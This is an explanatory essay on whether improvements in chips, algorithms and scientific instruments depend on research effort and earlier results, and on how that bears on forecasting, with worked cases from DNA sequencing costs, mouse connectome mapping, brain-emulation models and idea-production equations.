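# Whether improvements in hardware and algorithms depend on earlier research, and what that means for forecasting them

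## What it means for progress to depend on research

The cost of a large calculation is the price of each arithmetic operation multiplied by the number of operations the method needs. Both have fallen enormously since the first electronic computers, through the work of chip designers, factory engineers, mathematicians and programmers using budgets, laboratories and computers of their own. People who forecast AI, or any other field that relies on heavy computation, often assume that both will keep falling, although nobody has yet done the work required. Whether this undermines a forecast depends on what "depends on research" means, because the phrase can describe several different relations.

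### Extending a trend

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a calculation that costs $100 million today will cost $10 million. This requires a tenfold fall in the price of compute, the amount of calculation used, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, fitted a trend to the AI chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 and found that performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year. At that rate, the tenfold fall takes just under six years. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 36 to 66 per cent a year, which gives a range of four and a half to seven and a half years. The forecast changes much more if she uses a trend from a different period. AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, looked at hardware prices around 2017 and estimated that they had recently been falling tenfold every 10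 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the longer run.

While the line rose, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data grew from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Chip sales help fund research, though they don't measure research spending directly. A forecaster who extends the line into the 2030s is therefore assuming either that money and engineers will keep arriving at roughly the recent rate, or that chips would have improved just as fast without them, usually without having decided which.

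A calculation can become affordable because its price falls or because someone is willing to pay more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for more than three quarters of the growth in compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, probably the best-known forecast of this kind, treated price and spending separately. As *Transformative AI and Compute* describes it, she drew one curve for the price of compute, one for willingness to spend and one for algorithmic progress, and multiplied them. She forecast that the compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain, and she thought this hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of her model.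 A later check, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that the yearly growth of her multiplied total was too low. Each of her curves depends only on the calendar year, so a change in one doesn't affect the others.

### Exogenous and endogenous

Economists use the words exogenous and endogenous for the choice Cotra made. A quantity is exogenous if the modeller sets its path from outside the model, so that nothing inside can change it. It is endogenous if the model determines it, so that it changes with research effort (the people, experiments and computing put into research in a given period) or with earlier results. Nordhaus (2011) observed in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that technology is exogenous in most models of climate policy, advancing at a rate that depends on fundamental science and not on prices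 or taxes.

"Exogenous" and "endogenous" describe how a model treats technical progress, not what causes progress in the world. The standard example is Robert Solow's growth theory of the 1950s, which made technical progress "an exogenous function of time, like Moore's Law" (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), in the words of Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*. Solow knew that technical change might be endogenous, according to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, but he left its causes out of his model. Paul Romer later included them. In his theory, firms and researchers create new technology on purpose, for reasons that the model can represent, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018).

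The same quantity can be exogenous in one forecast and endogenous in another. A university group planning to buy eight graphics processors can treat chip prices as exogenous, because its order will not change what Nvidia spends on design. A forecast for the whole AI industry cannot, because the industry's orders make up most of the market and pay for the next generation of chips.

### Three kinds of dependence

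The first possibility is that progress depends on current research effort, so that fewer researchers this year would mean fewer improvements next year. Epoch AI's chip data give a rough idea of what happens without new designs. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the H100 and its close relative the H200, which Nvidia sold throughout the period, rose from 0.80 to 1.00 on an index of performance per dollar. That is about 8 per cent a year, all of it due to a lower estimated price and inflation, compared with 49 per cent for the market as a whole, where buyers largely drove the increase by moving to newly designed chips. The comparison is loose, since an H100 without successors would have sold at some other price. *Transformative AI and Compute*, following Cotra, also describes an opposite effect. If innovation slows, each design stays in production for longer, makers spread its research cost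 over more units, and competition pushes the price down. A slowdown in chip research would therefore slow gains in performance per dollar, but by less than the number of engineers alone would suggest.

Progress may also depend on earlier results, which could speed it up or slow it down overall. Ideas do not wear out, and anybody can use them to find new ones, but researchers tend to take the easy gains first, which leaves the harder ones for later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example in which the remaining gains have a hard limit. A kernel is the low-level program that carries out one step of a calculation on a chip. If today's kernels already reach 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, future work can at most double it, however many engineers are added. For algorithms without a nearby limit, the net effect of earlier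 results is an empirical question, and economists represent that effect with a single term in an equation for the rate of new results.

Finally, progress depends on other technologies that are improving at the same time. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw pictures on screens, which largely involves doing many small multiplications in parallel. Training a neural network requires the same kind of calculation, so AI researchers adopted a chip that had been developed for other reasons. A forecast based on the number of AI researchers would have missed this. Algorithmic progress now also depends on chips, because AI companies run experiments to find better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experimental work and 10 per cent on final training runs. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the search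 for better methods would probably slow.

A shock has different effects under each of these relations. If research funding were halved, the flow of new results would shrink, perhaps within a year or two, but existing chips and published methods would still be useful. A halt in a neighbouring technology may have no visible effect for years, until the field that borrowed from it has used up what it borrowed. A forecaster who knows only that progress "depends on research" cannot tell which of these effects to expect.

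### Cheaper operations, fewer operations

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines hardware price-performance as the computational resources available for a given investment. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from an H100 chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second and costs about $40,000. Over a year, that chip would perform roughly 10^18 operations for each dollar of its purchase price.

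That figure reflects pricing as well as engineering. Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years on 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years on 32-bit, while release prices doubled about every five years. After adjusting for the price rise, price-performance doubled only about every 2 and 2.5 years, respectively. Profit margins also affect price-performance. Google's own chips look like very good value in Epoch AI's figures partly because Google pays close to production cost for them, whereas Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin.

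Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed result. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

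Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. Suppose a calculation needs 12 units of compute at $1,000 each, for a total of $12,000. If better hardware cuts the price of a unit to $250 and a better algorithm cuts the number of units needed to 4, the same result costs $1,000. The fourfold hardware gain and the threefold algorithmic gain together make it 12 times cheaper.

This accounting is always correct, provided that both numbers refer to the same operations on the same machine. A method that needs a third of the operations but keeps the chip only half as busy saves a factor of 1.5, not 3. The accounting holds for one fixed result. To apply the factor of 3 to a much larger calculation, the forecaster has to assume that the new method saves the same proportion at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that this assumption is false for AI training.

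Multiplying the 4 and the 3 does not show that they are independent. Suppose researchers found the better method by running thousands of trials, which they could afford only because hardware had become 4 times cheaper. If it had become only 2 times cheaper, they would have run fewer trials and perhaps found a method that saved a factor of 2. A forecaster who treats the factors as independent would predict a 6-fold saving in that case, but the actual saving would be 4-fold. A forecaster who accounts for the dependence would agree that the past saving was 12-fold, and the two forecasts would differ only if one of the inputs departed from its past trend.

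Independence also affects how sure a forecaster can be. Suppose the forecasts for hardware and algorithms are each typically off by a factor of two. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the forecast for the product of the two is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. If a single cause, such as a funding collapse, drives both errors, the forecast for the product is off by a factor of four.

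### Dependence and predictability

A quantity that depends on research can still be easy to forecast. Cunningham and colleagues use a working figure of tripling every year for algorithmic efficiency in AI, and the same figure for the research staff and experimental computing behind it. A quantity whose inputs triple every year can grow very steadily, and someone who knew nothing about staff or experiments could have forecast it by extending the past trend. How well this method has worked in practice varies from one technology to another.

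Quantities that don't depend on research effort can also change abruptly, as US export rules show in the chip market. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers to comply with those rules, and in Epoch AI's data it delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. A rule change can alter within a week how much computing a Chinese laboratory gets for its money, without any change in engineering. A forecast may also be vague because its target is poorly understood. In 2015, AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* estimated that matching the computing of a human brain would cost between $3 and $1 trillion an hour, a range that wide because nobody knew how much computing a brain does. The resulting date could fall anywhere within about half a century.

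When everything grows at a constant rate, however, the record contains almost no information about what depends on what. Nordhaus showed this for learning curves, the idea that costs fall as producers gain experience. In his example, costs fall by 1 per cent a year for outside reasons, and experience has no effect. Demand grows by 4 per cent a year regardless of price and by another 1 per cent because the product is getting cheaper, so cumulative output, the measure of experience, grows by 5 per cent. An analyst who divides the 1 per cent fall in costs by the 5 per cent growth in output will report that each extra 1 per cent of experience cuts costs by 0.2 per cent. That estimate fits the data perfectly even though the true effect is zero.

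The error doesn't affect forecasts as long as output keeps growing at 5 per cent a year, because the false theory and the true one then predict the same costs. If growth in cumulative output falls to 1 per cent, the true theory still predicts that costs will fall by 1 per cent a year, while the false one predicts a fall of only 0.2 per cent.

It therefore matters whether a forecast is unconditional or conditional. An unconditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen, all things considered, so it explicitly or implicitly includes a forecast of the inputs. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if some input, such as funding, follows a given path. In the Academy's account, Nordhaus's climate model produces conditional forecasts, with a separate emissions path for each of four sets of policies. These range from no new measures after 2015 to carbon taxes high enough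 to keep warming below 2.5°C. A forecaster can turn conditional forecasts into an unconditional one by averaging them, weighted by the probability of each input path.

A bare trend line can serve as an unconditional forecast if the inputs are likely to go on as before. It can't be used to predict what would happen if an input changed, because it doesn't include that input. Kenneth Arrow made this objection in 1962, calling trend projections "not policy variables" (quoted by Geanakoplos). On the working figures of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency in AI would improve about 240-fold in five years if research effort kept tripling annually. If effort grew only 1.5-fold a year, and progress had already slowed to the same rate, the improvement would be less than 8-fold. These figures are rough, and progress would take time to slow. But estimating the effect of a funding squeeze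 requires a conditional figure of this kind, which depends on a claim about what causes progress.

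## Scientific instruments as products and tools of research

The view that progress begins with basic research has guided American science policy since the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, set out this view in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), arguing that industry and medicine depend on the findings of basic research. Brooks (1988), in *The Research University*, wrote that Bush's report was still essentially the charter of national science policy. Historians call this sequence, from discovery to application to product, the linear model. A forecaster who accepts it can treat science as exogenous and technology as its delayed result.

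Good examples support the model. Nobody could have designed a nuclear reactor before the discovery of fission in 1938. Even Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, which ran a century before anyone had a theory of heat engines, used what seventeenth-century experimenters had learned about vacuums and air pressure. Brooks, in *The relationship between science and technology*, listed at least six ways in which science contributes to technology. They include new ideas, ways of judging whether a design is feasible, and laboratory instruments that industry later adopts, such as the particle accelerators that chip makers adapted to shoot impurity atoms into silicon.

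### Causation in both directions

Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian at Stanford, attacked the linear model in *How Exogenous Is Science?* (1983). He began with the economist Simon Kuznets's argument that the distinctive feature of modern industrial societies was their success in applying scientific knowledge. This posed a problem for economists, because if science developed entirely independently of the economy, the main cause of economic growth would lie outside their field. Other economists had already shown that technology responds to costs and profits. Rosenberg argued that if technology also shapes what scientists study and what they are able to find, then science responds indirectly to costs and profits too.

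Most of the essay defends the second step. Engineers often know that something works long before anyone knows why. The metallurgist Alfred Wilm noticed inconsistent hardness readings in some aluminium samples and found that the alloy grew harder with age. Manufacturers used the alloy, duralumin, in aircraft and Zeppelins during the First World War, but researchers explained the hardening only later, with X-ray diffraction and the electron microscope. Frederick Taylor, who helped to develop high-speed tool steel in 1898, did not know even the basic metallurgy of his time. Much technology therefore does not depend on recent science. Szmrecsányi (2006), in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Portuguese translation of the essay, reads Rosenberg as claiming that technology comes before science both logically and in time. Rosenberg was more careful, and granted that this order is less common in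 research-based industries, such as electrical ones.

Technology also gives scientists problems and observations. After American Telephone and Telegraph opened its overseas radio service in the late 1920s, its research arm, Bell Labs, asked Karl Jansky to find out what caused the static. In 1932 he reported a steady hiss that turned out to come from the stars, and this discovery began radio astronomy. About thirty years later Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, also at Bell Labs, were tracing noise in an antenna built for communications satellites when they found the background radiation that cosmologists now regard as confirmation of the big bang. Rosenberg pointed out that both discoveries relied on very sensitive equipment that Bell Labs had developed for more practical work.

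A successful technology then draws people and money into the science behind it. Hardly any American university taught solid-state physics before the transistor, and Bell Labs couldn't hire people who knew the subject. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, taught it to his colleagues during working hours, and in 1952 he gave a six-day course for professors from about thirty universities. By the time Rosenberg wrote, solid-state physics was the largest branch of physics. The laser drew people and money into optics in a similar way.

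Rosenberg treated instruments only briefly, because he thought a proper account would amount to a history of science over four hundred years. He argued that improvements in the microscope, the cyclotron, the ultracentrifuge and the computer each opened some fields sooner than others, and so affected how fast each field advanced. But he acknowledged that an instrument can be available long before anyone has the idea that makes it useful, since people had looked at bacteria through microscopes for about two centuries before Louis Pasteur formulated a germ theory of disease. Rosenberg also acknowledged that laboratories invest in an instrument partly because they already want to advance a particular science.

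In *The science/technology relationship, the craft of experimental science* (1984), Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, traced many breakthroughs to new laboratory techniques, which let experimenters see or make things that no theory had predicted. Galileo's telescope, for example, grew out of the spectacle makers' trade, and when he pointed it at Jupiter in 1610 he found four moons he had not been looking for. Price's last lecture was about the craftsmen and experimenters behind such work, people "with brains in their fingertips", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price*. Forecasting is harder on Price's view than on Rosenberg's, because nobody can predict what a new lens will reveal, while demand for better telephones gives some idea of what telephone engineers will work on.

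Joel Mokyr writes in the Society for the History of Technology's *Nathan Rosenberg* that historians of technology have since "heaped scorn" on the linear model. The philosophical essay *Building on What We Have Learned* is more reserved. It re-examines the battery and the steam engine, two favourite examples of technology coming first, and finds that the full story is far richer than a linear progression starting with technology, though the inventions clearly inspired much of the science that followed. Rosenberg chose his cases to show that technology influences science, and they do, but they don't measure what share of scientific progress comes from technology, which is the number a forecaster would want.

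He also used "endogenous" differently from how a forecaster would. According to *The Value of Models* (2003), a set of notes on one of his talks, he meant that innovation responds to market forces. A strong market can lead a laboratory to look for a better instrument, but whether the laboratory can build one depends on other research. The cost of reading DNA shows how much difference that research can make.

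### The price of a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has published the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds, starting with September 2001, when it was about $95 million. By October 2007 the cost had fallen to about $7.1 million, a decline of roughly 35 per cent a year with no large breaks. The middle column shows what a forecaster would have predicted by extending that trend.

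| Date | Extension of the 2001–2007 trend | Institute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | $6.4 million | $3.1 million |
| January 2009 | $4.2 million | $230,000 |
| January 2010 | $2.7 million | $47,000 |
| January 2011 | $1.8 million | $21,000 |

By January 2011 the forecast would have been too high by a factor of about 85. The old trend would have reached $21,000 only in 2021.

The laboratories had changed machines. Until October 2007, the institute's figures cover sequencing by the method that Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s. A laboratory makes copies of a DNA fragment that stop at different letters, then sorts them by length in a thin glass tube. A typical machine handled 96 tubes at once. From January 2008, the figures cover a new generation of instruments. In the most successful design, from the British company Solexa, millions of fragments stick to a glass surface and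 an enzyme copies each one into a small cluster. The machine adds one fluorescent letter to every cluster, photographs the surface to record that letter for millions of fragments at once, strips off the dye and repeats.

Solexa's DNA sequencing machines depended on several earlier results that had little to do with making Sanger's method cheaper. Biochemists learned to copy DNA in a test tube in the 1980s. In the late 1990s, chemists at Cambridge began developing DNA letters that block the next one from attaching until the machine removes the block. The machines also needed sensitive digital cameras, and computers to turn the pictures into text. The first ones read only about 35 letters at a time, and such short pieces were hard to assemble into a human genome without a finished one for comparison. The Human Genome Project had produced that reference by 2003 with older sequencing machines.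 *Experience generalized* notes that the project also depended on computing, because algorithms pieced the fragments together into whole chromosomes.

So the old instruments helped make their replacements useful. The institute had also been funding research since 2004 towards sequencing a genome for $1,000, but its cost series excludes technology development. A forecaster extending that series would have had no data on the spending that did most to change the trend.

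The series understates how much the machines improved, because errors are harder to catch in short fragments, so each position must be read more times. The institute assumed about six reads per position with Sanger's method and about thirty with the new short-read machines. Between October 2007 and January 2011, the cost of sequencing a million letters fell about 1,700-fold, but the cost of a usable genome fell only about 340-fold.

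A forecaster watching the prerequisites would have had a warning. The company 454 Life Sciences began selling a new type of sequencer in 2005. In May 2007 it presented James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, with his own genome, which had reportedly cost about $1 million, when the institute's figure was still about $9 million. But the forecaster would also have had to distinguish the machines that would soon succeed from those that would take longer to develop. Researchers had been working since around 1990 on reading DNA by pulling it through a tiny pore, and the first such instrument reached customers only in 2014.

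The new trend would not have been a good guide for long either. Costs fell about fivefold a year between January 2008 and January 2011. Two more years at that rate would have brought the cost of a genome to about $750, but the institute reported about $5,700 for January 2013. By 2022 the cost was near $500. The average decline from 2011 to 2022 was about 28 per cent a year, fairly close to the rate before the new machines arrived.

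### Mapping a mouse brain

Interpreting the images has been the expensive step in brain mapping. A connectome is a map of every neuron in a brain and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut a brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two that are separate, so people have to check its work, which the field calls proofreading.

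*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports a 2023 estimate by Wellcome, a British research charity, of what it would take to map the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Imaging is therefore between 1 and 4 per cent of the combined cost. Even an accurate forecast of microscopy prices would not predict the cost of the project, which depends mostly on proofreading.

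The right thing to forecast was a better tracing algorithm. Proofreading one mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more, so proofreading 70 million would take about 2.8 billion hours. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. For each possible join between two fragments, the network scores how closely the result resembles a real neuron, based on features such as branching and curvature. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. That would reduce Wellcome's range for the cost of proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as imaging. Better microscopes would then matter again, because further improvements to the algorithm could save at most about half of the remaining total.

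Two other techniques reduce the cost. Expansion microscopy soaks brain tissue in a polymer that swells and can enlarge the tissue twentyfold, so that ordinary light microscopes can show details that once required electron microscopes. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, labels neurons with combinations of proteins that make each cell show up in its own colour, which makes the neurons easier to trace with software. With all three advances, Schons thinks a first mouse map could cost between $100 million and the low hundreds of millions, and suggests about five years might be enough.

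The estimate has therefore fallen by a factor of about 25 to 200 in three years, but nobody has yet made a map at the new price. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading in rodents at about $1,000 a neuron, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. In a separate project, researchers recorded 70,000 neurons from a single larval zebrafish. Proofreading was the most laborious part of that project and was still going on when Schons wrote. His lower figure assumes that software will take over nearly all of this work. Many specialists he consulted expect that soon, but it depends on research that has not yet succeeded.

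PATHFINDER also shows that proofreading by hand was worth paying for at the old prices, because the network learned from neurons that people had checked. If laboratories had waited for cheaper software before checking any neurons, the developers would have had much less to train it on.

### When every prerequisite has to arrive

To run a brain on a computer, which is called whole brain emulation, researchers would need more than a map. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated when emulation might become possible. He wrote a program that drew uncertain quantities at random, calculated an arrival date from them, and repeated this 100,000 times. He assumed that emulation requires enough affordable computing, a way to scan a whole brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, so the arrival date in each run was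 the date when the last of these became available.

For computing, the program first drew how much biological detail an emulation needs, which sets the number of operations required. It then drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a future path for computing per dollar, which was fitted to past data and eventually levelled off. The hardware date was the year when the budget could buy enough operations. For scanning and understanding, the program drew a year within the next three decades when serious research would begin. Scanning then took about ten years, give or take ten. The time needed for understanding varied much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

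In a fifth of all runs, computing levelled off too soon and emulation never arrived. In the runs where emulation did arrive, it came before 2064 half the time, and the middle half of arrival dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Computing was the last prerequisite to be met in 56 per cent of these runs, understanding in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

These results depend heavily on an exogenous hardware curve. When Sandberg replaced his data with an older set by Nordhaus, the median moved only five years, to 2059, but the share of runs that never succeeded rose from 20 to 51 per cent. When he fitted a plain exponential with no ceiling on computing, the median moved to 2115. Removing the ceiling delayed emulation because the plain exponential followed the slow average growth of the whole historical record, while the curve with a ceiling could follow the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg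 called the model largely a combination of his own guesses and said readers should take its predictions "with a great deal of salt".

The three dates are only partly connected. Scanning and understanding share a starting year, so a late start delays both, but the hardware date is independent of them. If all three prerequisites tended to be early or late together, early success would be more likely, even with the same individual odds. Suppose, for simplicity, that each has a 50 per cent chance of being ready by 2060. The chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight if they are independent and one in two if they always arrive together.

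Dependence can also delay the result if one task can't begin until another is finished. Suppose research starts in 2030, scanning takes 10 years and understanding takes 25. In Sandberg's model, both start in 2030, so understanding is complete in 2055. If scientists can only learn to interpret whole-brain scans once they have some, work on understanding starts in 2040 and finishes in 2065. Sandberg suggested that a later version should include feedback between the two, since good scanning methods would probably speed up neuroscience and vice versa. PATHFINDER adds a link between computing and scanning that his model leaves out, because cheaper chips make it easier to train the networks that trace neurons.

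When one prerequisite lags, faster progress in the others builds up a surplus without bringing forward the date of the first emulation. If understanding arrives in 2070 and the hardware was ready in 2045, computing has had 25 years to get cheaper, and the first project to succeed could run a great many emulations almost immediately. In some of Sandberg's runs, a million dollars bought billions of them on the first day, though he doubted how much weight such extreme cases deserve. A lag in hardware would give more warning, because researchers could emulate small animals first and watch as emulating a human brain became more affordable.

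By 2026 the main obstacle appeared to be a shortage of data, especially recordings of living neurons, which was not the main delay in most of Sandberg's runs. Schons estimates that a very simple simulation of a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors, and large AI companies already own several times that many. Optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, but a mouse would require recording all 70 million 200 times a second, a 700-fold gap. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, the best recording covers about half of them for a few minutes. Schons still guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s, with a possible delay of 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will shorten this much, because dozens of steps must be done in sequence and many are limited by the speed of chemical processes.

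## How the dependence is modelled and measured

Growth economists combine research effort and earlier results in a single equation, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. He wanted to explain the productivity of whole economies, but researchers have since used it for computer chips, crops, medicines and software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review the ways of fitting it to data. With A for the level of a technology, R for research effort and c for a constant, it reads:

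improvement per year = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort increases the rate of improvement at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much improvement this year. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 41 per cent more, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0, the number of researchers makes no difference.

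The exponent β (beta) describes how earlier progress changes the difficulty of the next step. If β is 0, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement. If β is 1, it yields the same absolute improvement, so a team that raised a program's speed from 100 to 110 last year will raise it to 120 this year, a smaller percentage gain. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier results help researchers, but not enough to keep percentage growth steady. If β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. If β is negative, the percentage improvement grows over time without any increase in effort.

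Paul Romer's 1990 theory corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 0, which makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. This is hard to reconcile with American history. Between 1948 and 2014, the estimated research input of the United States grew by about 5 per cent a year, or nearly 30-fold, while productivity grew by an average of 1.4 per cent a year. A positive β can explain this, because the extra researchers then offset the rising difficulty of research.

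### The return to research

Suppose effort and technology both grow at constant rates. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, since one divided by the other sets that rate. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of the technology. Setting them equal gives:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the return is 2, so research effort growing by 5 per cent a year sustains technical progress of 10 per cent a year.

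Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the same ratio as the number of times a technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. With a ratio of 1, each doubling of the technology takes twice as much research as the one before. With a ratio of 2, it takes 1.4 times as much, and with a ratio of 0.5, four times as much. A ratio of 1 becomes a critical threshold only if the technology supplies its own research effort, as AI systems might.

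### When effort stops growing

The equation also describes what happens off the steady path. If a technology with a β of 0.2 improves at a continuous rate of 0.35 a year, or about 42 per cent, R^λ must grow at 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 a year to sustain that rate. With a λ of 1, the research workforce must grow by about 7 per cent a year. If hiring stops and nobody leaves, research effort stays at its current level.

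If A is 1 at that moment, the growth rate becomes 0.35 ÷ A^0.2. The quantity A^0.2 then rises by 0.07 every year, so after t years it equals 1 + 0.07t. So A = (1 + 0.07t)^5, and its growth rate is 0.35 ÷ (1 + 0.07t).

| Years after hiring stops | Level on the old trend | Actual level | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 33 | 14 | 0.21 |
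| 20 | 1,100 | 80 | 0.15 |

After a year the technology is just over 1 per cent below its old trend, which few measurements could detect. After three years it is 9 per cent below, and the shortfall becomes obvious only later. The growth rate takes about 14 years to halve. Because a trend can bend this slowly after the effort behind it stops growing, one that still looks straight is poor evidence that effort is still growing.

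A cut in effort would show up sooner. If half the researchers left, the growth rate would fall at once from 0.35 to 0.175 with λ = 1, or to about 0.27 with λ = 0.4.

After a stall, growth slows sooner if β is higher. The growth rate halves after 1 ÷ (β × the initial growth rate) years. With a β of 1 instead of the table's 0.2, it halves in less than three years, and the technology improves only 4.5-fold in ten years. Central estimates of β for software run from about 0.5 to 1.3, so software trends would probably slow sooner than the one in the table.

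### Counting research effort

Estimating the return to research requires a number for R. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who wrote the best-known study of research productivity across industries, looked at many more technologies than they could include. For example, they wanted to use Nordhaus's series for the price of light, but they did not know how to add up the research on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had lowered that price. DNA sequencing presents the same difficulty, because a count of the people improving Sanger's method would leave out the chemists and camera makers whose work replaced it.

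The estimated return to research also depends on who is counted as working in the field. Erdil and colleagues point out that, for a chess program, one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster. Suppose the leading teams grow from 10 people to 100 in a decade, while the wider field grows from 1,000 to 2,000. If the technology improves at a rate of 0.35 a year, the narrow count gives a return to research of 1.5 and the wide count gives 5.

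Measuring research by spending instead of headcount is also imperfect, because when firms compete for the same engineers, part of any budget increase goes into higher pay. Bloom and his co-authors corrected for this by dividing spending by the earnings of university graduates, although a typical graduate of 1949 differed a good deal from one of 2015. Patent counts can jump when the law changes, even if laboratories are doing the same work.

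AI research is a more complicated case because it uses both people and large amounts of computing. Cunningham and colleagues combine these inputs by weighting the growth rate of each by its share of spending. In the estimates they collect, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, staff numbers at leading companies grow two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If staff grow 2.5-fold and have a weight of one third, and chips have a weight of two thirds, research effort grows threefold a year, which is the working figure they use. They also use threefold annual growth for algorithmic efficiency, so the return to research is about 1.

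That figure is uncertain because estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold a year, for all stages of development together. Even if effort does triple every year, the return could be anywhere between 0.8 and 2.1. Companies have also published nothing about how much computing they use to run AI systems as research assistants.

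The level of the technology can be as uncertain as the research effort. One set of figures for Chinese productivity after 1978 shows growth of 3.6 per cent a year, while another shows almost none, largely because the two use different estimates of China's output. Dividing either growth rate by the growth of Chinese research would give an estimate of the return to research that looks precise but is unreliable.

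### The identification problem

To estimate λ, an analyst needs periods when effort was unusually high or low for the level the technology had reached, and to estimate β, she needs periods when the technology was unusually advanced or backward for the amount of effort. If both had grown smoothly and exponentially, there would be no such periods, and better data would not be enough to estimate either parameter.

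In the example above, effort grew at 0.07 a year and the technology at 0.35 before hiring stopped. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.2 fit that record perfectly, as do a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, or any other pair in the same ratio. Setting both exponents to 0 also fits perfectly, which is Nordhaus's point about learning curves. Because the record fits all these values equally well, which economists call an identification problem, it can be used to estimate the return to research only if one already assumes that effort matters.

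Forecasts can differ even when the ratio of λ to β, the return to research, is known. Suppose a technology doubles every nine months and its return to research is 1.4. That return could come from a λ of 1.4 and a β of 1, or from a λ of 0.42 and a β of 0.3. If the old trend continued, the technology would improve about 100-fold in five years. If research effort stopped growing, it would improve about 18-fold over the same period with the lower β and only 6-fold with the higher one. Both pairs of values fit the steady record equally well, so the record gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

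When two series move together on a logarithmic scale, their separate effects are harder to estimate. Erdil and colleagues examined the American data that Bloom and his co-authors had used on research input and total factor productivity (the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain). The correlation between the logarithms of the two series was 0.974, which made 67 annual observations about as informative as 3 uncorrelated ones.

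When they fitted the equation, they estimated β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and λ at 1.3 (standard error 0.8). The ratio of λ to β was estimated much more precisely, at about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided that λ was above zero. But they could not rule out that λ was zero (p = 0.13), and they concluded that the data give only weak support to the idea that this measure of research drives American productivity at all. This does not show that research is useless, because a bad measure of effort would produce the same result, as would a good measure that had grown too steadily.

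### Estimates for software

Chess offers a better test because effort has varied more. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test each proposed change by having versions of the program play each other on volunteers' computers. Erdil and colleagues measured effort from 2013 to 2024 by the number of these tests completed per day. They measured the level of the technology by converting 255 ratings of the program's playing strength into savings in computing. A gain of about 99 rating points counts as a doubling of efficiency, because running the old version on hardware twice as fast gives the same gain.

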